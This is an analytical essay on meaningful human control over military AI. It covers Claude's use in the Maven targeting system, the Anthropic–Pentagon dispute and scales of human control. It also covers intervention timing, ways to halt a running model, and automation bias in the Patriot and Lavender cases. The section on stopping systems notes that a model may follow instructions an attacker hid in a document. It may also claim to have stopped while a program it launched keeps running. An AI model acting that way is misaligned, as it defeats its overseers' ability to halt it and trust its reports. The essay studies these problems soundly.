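# Meaningful human control and a developer's power to halt a military AI system

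## Who can stop a military AI system, and at what point

Meaningful human control is the demand that people understand a use of force, influence it and remain responsible for it enough that it counts as theirs. Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on the law of weapons, brought the phrase into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. According to The Cove, a professional-development site of the Australian Army, the UK Ministry of Defence has since adopted it in its doctrine.

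Theorists disagree about what makes control meaningful, but most of them have had commanders and weapon operators in mind. Commercial AI involves more people, because armed forces now use language models from private companies. These are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions and carry out instructions. A contractor, whoever runs the computers, a defence ministry, analysts, lawyers, a commander and a weapon crew all come between the company and a missile strike. Nearly all of them can stop something, but what they can stop and how late they can stop it vary greatly. In 2026, the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) disputed in court whether Anthropic had sought a veto over military operations.

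### Claude inside Maven

Anthropic's language model, Claude, used to be part of the Maven Smart System, the US military's main software for intelligence and targeting. Project Maven, the programme behind it, began in 2017. Google, an early partner, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data-analysis company Palantir took its place. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a single map that shows drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. In 2024, the version used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Computer-vision models, which recognise objects in images, put a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a box, compare the available aircraft or launchers by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike, and watch the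 effect on the same screen.

Palantir is the integrator, the contractor that builds a developer's model into a military product and sells that product to the armed forces. Maven connects to language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform. Claude was added this way after Palantir and Anthropic announced a partnership in November 2024. For a long time it was the only language model Maven used, because Anthropic was the first leading AI company to get its models onto classified networks.

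Claude's role there is only partly public. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, has said that language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intentions, work out possible courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) gives Claude a smaller role, as an add-on with a sophisticated interface that helped other modules work together but did not itself recommend targets; the components that fuse data and assess bomb damage are older than any language model. Both accounts rely on unclassified material, and they are not fully consistent, because a proposed course of action can come very close to a recommendation.

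Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, quotes Pentagon officials who said Maven had over 100,000 users, twice as many as in January, and credited it with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran. Maven no longer uses Claude. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reports that Sankar, Palantir's technology chief, said in October 2026 that the Pentagon had already replaced Anthropic's models with others from xAI, OpenAI and Google and with open-weight models, which anyone can download.

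### One request, from training to release

Suppose an analyst is working at Central Command in March 2026, when Claude was still in place. Maven has flagged several hundred vehicles near an Iranian base, and the analyst asks Claude which are likely to be missile launchers. The request is invented, but the people involved are real.

Anthropic has the first chance to stop a system, months before anyone enters a prompt. When it trained Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, it could decline to supply the models or train them to refuse certain requests. Something similar happened by accident in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a US health agency. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on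 Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Once a model is in service on a military network, the developer can only withhold the next one, and the old model keeps running.

Palantir could take Claude out of Maven, or send the analyst's question to a different model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*) that swapping models was simple, but Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said that integrating a new model into classified systems took a lot of work. They can both be right, because the switch is quick once a replacement has its security approvals, but getting those approvals is slow.

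Whoever runs the computers and the network can cut off access to the model. This is fast, but it ends every use at once, the supply clerk's as well as the targeting analyst's. Several civilian agencies moved quickly on 27 February 2026, the day President Trump ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products. The Office of Personnel Management announced that it had blocked Claude with immediate effect, and the Department of Homeland Security's leadership later called for firewall blocks for all its users.

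The Department of War deliberately moved far more slowly with its own systems. It gave its components 180 days from early March to remove Anthropic's products, to avoid losing a working tool in the middle of a war. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, Michael told reporters, and the Maven work had moved "months ago". Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, adds that Claude had by then become deeply intertwined with the systems of the military and its vendors. In early October Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) carried the BBC's report that the Pentagon had stopped using the tools. The removal took about seven months, even though the department owned the networks and gave the orders.

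From the analyst onwards, a halt affects less of the system. The analyst cannot switch Claude off for anyone else but can stop a single lead by throwing out Claude's answer, going back to the imagery or correcting a wrong label. There are also fewer analysts than there used to be. According to an assessment that CSIS quotes, the US 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 to match the output of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day once took 50 people two weeks and now takes one person four hours. Cuts on this scale remove most of the people who might have noticed a mistake.

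A lead that survives goes into a longer process, which Defense One sets out in six steps, following the journalist Shashank Joshi:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets, and a list of places such as schools that nobody may strike.
3. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions.
4. A lawyer tells the commander what the consequences of various strikes would be.
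5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff turn the plan into orders for units.

Intelligence staff can keep a building off the target list. The lawyer can only advise, but the commander can refuse, which is roughly a veto. Pentagon policy requires people to select every target.

These powers are of little help if the people who hold them do not know there is something to stop. Early in the war, a Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed 175 people by Defense One's count. The Pentagon's preliminary investigation found that the building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base and had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. The data still listed the school as a military site, and nobody later in the process caught the error.

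The crew comes last and can hold fire until the weapon is released. After that, whether the weapon can be redirected or stopped depends on its type. A missile with a data link may still be redirected or called off, but an unguided bomb cannot.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Claude's part in this sequence was decision support. A decision-support system analyses, ranks or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. One example is a drone that circles an area and dives on any radar it detects.

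Militaries have mostly used language models for decision support. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the Pentagon used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous agent. Claude ran on top of existing software and had no connection to "effectors", the military term for whatever produces a physical result, so it could summarise intelligence but not fire anything. Anthropic held that Claude could not reliably conduct lethal autonomous warfare, and its terms for the Pentagon always prohibited that use.

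US policy depends on the same distinction. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, in its present form since January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies only to weapon systems, which on its face excludes an analyst's chatbot, even one used to process many targets. The requirement is also loose. "Appropriate" is a flexible term, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) notes, quoting a 2018 US government paper, and the judgment can lie in the decision to launch a weapon rather than in the choice of each target. A Pentagon statement in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive to claim that a human operator "has always been in the loop", which goes further than the directive's text.

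The wording may change because a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary of War Pete Hegseth to ask what would protect commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment if the revision sped up fielding. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues that even the term "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse it with related terms.

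In practice, the gap between the two kinds of system can be small. In *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, Rozouvan reports for the defence publisher Janes that parts of the software behind Maven allow so much automation that a person approves a target and the system then connects the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. This is still decision support by the definition above, because a person decides, but that approval may be the last action anyone has to take.

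The effect of a halt depends on the kind of system. If Claude had become unavailable in Maven in the middle of an operation, staff would still have had the map, the yellow boxes and the button that orders a strike. They would have worked more slowly, perhaps much more slowly. An intelligence official in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credits language models with a fivefold gain in targeting speed. Missiles already launched would have continued on their way. An autonomous weapon in flight is different, because stopping it requires a working link to the weapon itself.

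### Where the model runs

Whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it. With a hosted model, the supplier keeps the weights on servers it controls, and customers send their questions over a network. The supplier can therefore refuse a request, close an account or switch the service off. With a delivered model, the supplier hands over the weights, and they run on computers the supplier cannot access.

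Claude exists in both forms, with different safeguards. Those on the commercial version can detect activity that Anthropic considers harmful as it happens, and in some cases intervene. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. The monitor could not interfere with the model, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated it as undisputed that Anthropic also could not see the prompts or "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. In the invented example above, Anthropic would never have learned that the analyst had asked anything.

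### The right to halt and the ability to halt

The right to halt a system and the ability to halt it do not necessarily go together. The right is a legal or contractual entitlement to stop the system or end its use, while the ability is the technical means to make it stop while it is running.

| | Able to halt | Unable to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Entitled to halt | The Department of War, when it drops a model from its own networks: it may choose its suppliers, and it controls the machines. | Anthropic, had someone used Claude Gov for mass surveillance of Americans: its terms forbade that, but it could neither see the use nor stop it. |
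| Not entitled to halt | A cloud technician with the administrator password, whose employer has promised the military uninterrupted service. | The maker of an open-weight model, under a licence that sets no limits on use, after the military has downloaded a copy. |

A developer that has the right to stop a system but not the ability can still complain, sue or refuse to renew the contract. It can do so only after the event, and only if it finds out what happened. If it can't see the prompts, somebody has to tell it. The court called Anthropic's usage policy, the contract terms on what customers may not do with Claude, "a purely contractual limit".

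The technician's position is the one that worries a military buyer, because a supplier who can switch a system off might do so regardless of what the contract allows. In March 2026 Michael argued in writing that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during combat operations. The district court found nothing in the government's record showing how it could do so, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company, as Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

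## Advisory, supervisory and veto-level control

Someone who can object to a military action does not necessarily control it. How much control they have depends on whether an objection stops the action and whether the action goes ahead if they don't respond.

A party with advisory control can object to an action but cannot stop it. A military lawyer who warns a commander about a strike is in this position. A party with supervisory control watches a system run and may interrupt it, but the action proceeds unless the party does so in time. Under veto-level control, a party's refusal is binding. The strongest form is prior approval, where the action cannot proceed until the party consents.

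People use the word "veto" for two different arrangements. In one, the system acts by itself unless a controller cancels the action within a limited time. In the other, the system cannot act until a controller approves. A prompt refusal stops the action under either arrangement, but if the controller is asleep, overloaded, undecided or cut off, the action goes ahead under the first and does not under the second.

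| Kind of control | If the controller refuses | If the controller says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | The action can still go ahead. | The action can go ahead. |
| Supervisory, including a time-limited veto | The action stops, if the refusal arrives in time. | The action goes ahead. |
| Prior approval | The action does not happen. | The action does not happen. |

Navies use "veto" in the weaker sense. Under "command by veto", a warship's captain lets a trained officer make certain decisions, usually about defensive weapons, and steps in only to change or cancel one. The officer may assume the captain approves unless told otherwise. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in the Australian Army's journal, traces the practice to the Second World War and the decade after it, when radar and then guided weapons made naval combat too fast and complicated for one person to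 direct around the clock. The captain must be present or on a communication circuit, and remains accountable for what the officer does.

### In, on and out of the loop

People who debate autonomous weapons usually describe these differences by a person's relation to "the loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. In 2012 the campaign group Human Rights Watch divided robotic weapons into three kinds. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and use force only on a person's command. Human-on-the-loop weapons do both under the oversight of an operator who can override them. Human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. Lawyers still use these definitions, as DiNapoli (2026) does in *The End of the Loop*, an article on the Pentagon's use of AI.

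"In the loop" corresponds to prior approval, where the weapon needs a human command to act, and "on the loop" corresponds to supervision, where a human can override the weapon. Advisory control has no loop term of its own, because a lawyer whose advice the commander may disregard can neither withhold a necessary command nor override the weapon.

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, define the loop differently. Kaber and Endsley consider an operator who only accepts or rejects a computer's actions to be out of the loop already, because that person no longer controls the process directly and in real time. An official who promises to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean a job that these specialists would call out of the loop.

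A single weapon can operate at more than one level of human control. The Aegis combat system on Australia's Hobart-class destroyers can be programmed in advance to fire at any threat that meets set criteria unless a person intervenes, or to wait for a person to act before launching a missile. Other weapons can operate fully autonomously, but Just Security notes that only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous in service. Nothing in such a weapon prevents a commander from raising or lowering the level of control by changing an order.

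US policy defines an autonomous weapon mainly by whether it can attack "without further intervention by a human operator", a condition the Federation of American Scientists quoted when the Pentagon first issued its directive in 2012. A weapon that fires unless its operator objects meets that definition, so a weapon can be autonomous even when a person on the loop can veto its attacks.

The directive also covers stopping a weapon. In his letter to Hegseth, Gallego credited its current version with ensuring that weapons "allow for termination". DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the June 2026 memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the text and ordered annual reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate panel approved rules that would require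 human supervision, a way to intervene or terminate, and a fail-safe that enables manual control. These are all requirements for supervision, so a weapon could meet them without anyone approving its individual targets.

### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of control comes from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate undersea vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the day, so the two engineers set out the options between manual work and full automation. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains that they wanted to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the condensed form that most people now cite, the levels are roughly these:

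1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

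Up to level 4, the computer advises, and a person has to act before anything happens. Level 5 requires prior approval ("management by consent"), and level 6 allows a time-limited veto ("management by exception"). Cummings and Mitchell, in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, built a version of level 6 for a simulated mission in which one person supervised four armed drones. Up to 30 seconds before a drone armed or fired its weapon, a coloured box appeared on the screen, which the operator could use to cancel the action. If the operator did nothing, the drone went ahead. From level 7 upwards, the person can at best prevent the next action.

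At level 6, the computer in the 1978 original informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it", while the condensed list gives the person "a restricted time to veto". The difference matters for weapons because only the original wording requires that the person have enough time to intervene. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) noticed in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that the original table lists functions for requesting, selecting, approving, starting and reporting an action but none for stopping one, although level 6 needs it.

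Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for "a single elemental decisive step", but later researchers stretched it to cover whole systems and teams. Sheridan himself remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. A system can operate at different levels for different steps. For example, an air-defence system might let its operator veto the launch but then steer the interceptor with no human involvement. Calling the whole system "level 6" would hide the fact that the steering is fully automated.

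Johnson and colleagues also doubt that a higher number always means less human control. Even a computer that only offers options may settle most of the matter before the person chooses, if it filters the options and the person has no other way of knowing what they are. This applies to decision-support systems such as Maven, where an officer may have the full right to approve every strike but no control over which vehicles the software presented as launchers or left out.

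Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted the scale to weapons and cut it to five levels. At the first level, which gives people the most control, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the second, a person picks from a list of targets. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, a person has a limited time to veto the program's target. At the fifth, no person takes part in the attack. Sharkey, who chairs a group of experts that campaigns for arms control of robots, accepts only the first level without conditions. He would allow the second if people have the time and attention to deliberate over the list.

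He rejects the time-limited veto because, he argues, an attack that goes ahead unless someone objects undermines the presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians. He also rejects prior approval, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests, as the next section discusses. This second objection shows why it is not enough to ask what happens when an operator refuses or stays silent. Those questions establish what effect the operator's response has, but not whether the operator thought about a target before approving it.

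Even Sharkey's top level of control requires a means of quickly suspending or aborting the attack. A bus may drive up to the target a minute after a commander approves a strike, so the commander still needs supervisory control while the strike is under way.

The right level of control may also depend on how the weapon is used. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adopted Sharkey's levels with small changes and proposed "if-then" rules for choosing between them. The "if" part would describe the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its tasks, and the "then" part would state what kind of control the law requires for that use.

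### When a refusal comes too late

Under supervision, a refusal has no effect unless it takes hold before the action becomes irreversible. Four things have to fit into that time:

*time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to stop < time until the act is irreversible*

Intervention time starts when the first sign of trouble becomes available, even if nobody is looking at it. Noticing the sign can take most of that time. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, one overloaded operator left a drone circling over a target for nearly five minutes before he realised that it had stopped following its plan.

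In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods (1999) prepared air traffic controllers, pilots and dispatchers for a future system in which aircraft would choose their own routes and controllers would handle only the exceptions, then asked them to resolve invented incidents together. The controllers faced a dilemma over when to intervene. If they intervened early, they had little evidence to justify it and took on a lot of extra work, but if they waited for better evidence, they took over a situation that might already be getting worse. A computer that flags exceptions doesn't remove the dilemma, because somebody has to set the alarm's threshold in advance, and Dekker and Woods found that the alarm typically comes too early or too late.

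Sending a command in time depends on distance and a working link. In ballistic missile defence, a headquarters on shore may have an excellent picture of the threat and can alert the ship, but communication delays are too long for it to conduct the engagement accurately. The commander at sea therefore keeps the veto, even though the headquarters outranks the ship.

The deadline for human intervention depends on the weapon. It falls shortly before impact if the crew can call off a missile in flight, and at launch if they cannot. McFarland (2022), in *Minimum Levels of Human Intervention in Autonomous Attacks*, points out that states have long tolerated weapons that cannot be called off, including some missiles and the mines that armies and navies leave in place for long periods without direct supervision. Being unable to intervene late means that the last useful decision comes earlier, but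 it does not by itself make a weapon unlawful.

An air defence example with illustrative numbers shows how the condition can fail. A ship's radar detects a fast-approaching object, and the launch decision comes 20 seconds later. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the alert, 8 to check the object's course and radio signals and decide, and 1 to send an order. The system then takes 1 second to carry it out. One review therefore takes 13 seconds, which leaves 7 seconds before the launch decision.

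Now suppose two objects appear at the same time. The operator reviews them one after the other and finishes the second after 26 seconds, 6 seconds too late.

| | Review ends | Launch decision falls | Under supervision | Under prior approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First track | 13 seconds | 20 seconds | The operator's decision takes effect. | The operator's decision takes effect. |
| Second track | 26 seconds | 20 seconds | The system fires at it unreviewed. | The system leaves it alone. |

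The supervised system shoots down the second object without anyone having looked at it, even if it is an airliner, while the system that needs approval lets it keep approaching the ship, even if it is a missile. The operator is equally skilled and fast in both cases. Whoever configured the system decided how it would treat the second object, perhaps months earlier, by choosing what it does when the operator doesn't respond.

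A second operator could review the second track. Keeping each review under 10 seconds would leave time for both tracks, but with less thought given to each. If cancelling takes only a second or two, the operator could also cancel both launches immediately and review the tracks afterwards. That in effect turns supervision into prior approval, and leaves the ship just as exposed if one of the objects is a missile.

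The example optimistically assumes that the operator turns to the second track without delay. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* examines estimates of how many drones one person can manage. The estimates fell by up to 67% once the model included the time drones spend waiting while the operator deals with another drone, gets reoriented or catches up with a situation they have lost track of, which was the longest delay. Management by exception should reduce waiting, since most drones need no attention most of the time, but estimated capacity still fell by 36%.

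### Ways to stop a running system

Someone who decides in time to halt a system still needs a reliable way to do it. With a language model, the obvious method is to tell it to stop. This is convenient and usually works if the developer has trained the model to comply, but it relies on the component that may have gone wrong. The model processes the order as one more piece of text, so it may misinterpret the order, give more weight to an earlier instruction, or follow text that an attacker has hidden in a document. It may also report that it has stopped while a program it started elsewhere is still running.

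A dependable stop works regardless of how the model responds. It acts on something the model needs:

- **Computing.** An administrator ends the process that runs the model, or shuts down the server. The model produces nothing more there, but copies on other machines carry on, and so do tasks it has already handed to other software.
- **Credentials.** These are the passwords and digital keys that let the model's software open files, send messages or give orders to other systems. Once an administrator revokes them, those systems reject its requests. The model may go on producing text that no longer has any effect. Some systems check a key only at the start of a session, so the administrator may have to close open sessions as well.
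- **Power.** Cutting the electricity stops everything on the machine, including programs that have nothing to do with the problem.

The order to stop also needs a separate channel. If it travels through the same software as the model's other instructions, a single fault or intrusion can disable both. The Pentagon's 2012 directive listed degraded communications and enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure in autonomous weapons. Either could block a stop signal as easily as it could trigger an unwanted attack.

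A stop that works can still do harm if it comes in the middle of a task. A small helicopter drone that loses power to its rotors falls on whatever is underneath. With software, the damage can be harder to see. If an administrator shuts down a model halfway through copying a no-strike list of schools and hospitals into a new planning system, the planners could be left with a list that looks complete but is missing half its entries.

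Designers can reduce this danger by deciding in advance what state the system should stop in. The planning system could keep the old list in use until the new one is complete. A drone could circle or fly home. Builders of industrial machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and a controlled stop, in which the machine comes to rest before the power goes off. An AI system can combine the two. The operator asks the model to finish or undo its current step, which makes the stop tidier, and a separate mechanism cuts off the model's access after, say, ten seconds, whether or not it has complied.

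Some systems have no state that is safe in every situation. If an air-defence battery ceases fire, it avoids hitting an airliner but may leave a ship exposed to attack. Someone may have to take over manually, as the Senate panel's rules envisage, and that person needs to know what the machine was doing. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could barely see what the automatic process was doing. Although they had the authority and the controls to intervene, they did not know how their actions would interfere with the process's self-correction, and they frequently left faults to escalate.

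### The levels applied to a company

An AI company whose model a military uses can have the same three kinds of control, although it is much further from the action than a ship's captain or an air traffic controller.

Safety guidance is advisory. A developer might warn that its model is too unreliable to identify targets, but the customer can still use it for that purpose. Putting the same warning into a contract may give the developer a right to halt the use without giving it the ability to do so.

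Live monitoring gives a company supervisory control only if the company can see a use as it happens and interrupt it. The safeguards on the commercial version of Claude sometimes allow both, but the monitor on Claude Gov let Anthropic do neither. Monitoring that only produces a record can support a later complaint, but it gives the company no control over the recorded use.

The timing condition is hard for companies to meet. A model may answer an analyst within seconds, and no employee at the developer can read the request, understand its military context and refuse it that fast. Only an automatic filter could block the answer before it appears. An employee who reviews the request the next day can perhaps suspend the account, which prevents further requests but is too late to stop the one that caused concern.

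A developer's power to block a use can take either form of veto. The developer may be able to suspend a customer, in which case use continues until it acts, or the customer may need its consent before each new kind of use, in which case that use cannot begin until the developer agrees. Requiring consent means that a system can stop because the developer fails to respond. For example, a model that runs only while the developer renews a licence every month will stop if the developer goes bankrupt, its staff miss the date or the network link fails. This could happen during an operation, without anyone having decided to stop the model.

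The scope of the consent also matters. A company might approve intelligence analysis and refuse target selection, but have no say in any particular strike. It would then have a veto over a category of use, which it would exercise in the weeks before the military starts using the model. Approval of individual strikes would be a far larger power, because each attack would also require the consent of the company's staff, who would have 20 seconds to give it in the ship example.

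The refusals a developer trains into a model take effect at once and need no connection to the company, so they are the only one of these methods that can work on a closed network without anyone's help. But the developer has to choose them without knowing the circumstances in which they will apply. A refusal also depends on the model identifying the request correctly, so a user who describes a list of targets as a list of vehicles may get an answer.

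## How well people stop automated systems in practice

A person with the authority and time to stop an action can still let a mistake through. One common reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead people to follow wrong advice (an error of commission) or to do nothing because the system raised no alarm (an error of omission). People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice even though it is right.

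Both mistakes have cost lives in air defence, where crews have worked with highly automated weapons for decades.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its crew can fire interceptors at the hostile ones. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Both men in the Tornado and the pilot of the F/A-18 died.

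The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at night. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared on their radar. It indicated an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed.

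The crew had little to go on besides the symbol, for reasons that were mostly outside their control:

- The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land happened to fit them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the query, had a fault. It had probably lost power, and some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit.
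- Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted identification code, but the battery's equipment did not have the codes loaded.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their headquarters only by a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

Training made the crew even less likely to refuse to fire. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they had practised on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms. The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew met the timing condition from the previous section, because a minute is long enough to decide not to fire. But waiting would have meant risking their lives on the computer's label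 being wrong, with almost no independent evidence to go on.

In the second case, the system classified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Register (2004) relays a CBS report that Patriot operators had been seeing tracks of nonexistent missiles, and friendly aircraft labelled as incoming missiles. At least some crews therefore had good reason to doubt what their screens showed.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the whole campaign. It judged missile defence a substantial success because Patriot units had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. At that ratio, even a classifier that mistook only one sortie in 4,500 for a missile would raise about nine false alarms, as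 many as there were real missiles. An operator who saw a missile symbol would then have only an even chance that it was real.

The Board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This approach would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for airspace full of friendly aircraft. The Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

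More human control would not have prevented every such disaster. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, count this as algorithm aversion. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own, which was wrong.

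### Experiments with AI advice

Accident inquiries can't establish how often people make these mistakes, because nobody holds an inquiry when an operator overrules a bad recommendation. Experiments can measure the rate, although the few on military tasks took place in conditions very different from combat.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults from nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's, based on the shape of its wings, wing tips and tail. After five untimed practice rounds, participants did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. In most of these ten rounds, they gave an answer, received a recommendation, and could then change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, and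 whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still being tested.

People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice, people with a little more relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Few participants were specialists, though. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

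In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were at most 25 and had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the cadets switched to its answer an estimated 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the civilians.

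The cadets also paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when it was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the civilians.

These results are encouraging, but they don't prove that military training improves judgment. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in the practice rounds against 52% for the civilians. They also took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar. Participants were not tired or in danger, and they did ten rounds rather than hundreds. The design could not detect errors of omission, because every participant who had a chance to reconsider had just received a recommendation.

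Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of the easier rounds. This figure is hard to interpret, though I expect readers to take it as strong evidence of algorithm aversion.

The study counts people as following advice only if they switched answers, but its total of 516 cadet rounds is about what one would expect if every easier round with AI advice were included. The 45% would then include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

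Better AI may make human checking worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The system and its operators together can still let fewer errors through. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its operators catch half of the errors, so errors get through in 5% of cases. If a better system is wrong in 2% of cases and its operators catch a tenth of the errors, errors get through in 1.8% of cases. The second arrangement is safer, but the human check contributes almost nothing to that safety.

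### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claim about rushed human approval concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in the Gaza war. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, drawing on interviews with six intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also reported that the army had approved its wide use after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. Officers then reportedly spent as little as 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

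At that speed, one officer could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or less than nine days of continuous work. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, around 3,700 people were on it by mistake.

The Israeli military rejected this account, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also think the claim that operators had only seconds was probably incorrect, based on later reporting in the Washington Post. They think the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

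If they are right, the most important human decision was to accept 90% confidence, before any individual review. A commander who accepts that level accepts that about one in ten people on the list may be the wrong person. An officer reviewing a single name can catch such an error only with information Lavender did not already use and enough time to look at it.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that work that used to take hours or days now took seconds with the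 help of AI.

A simple calculation gives the average time available for a final review:

*seconds per target = number of teams × 86,400 ÷ number of targets*

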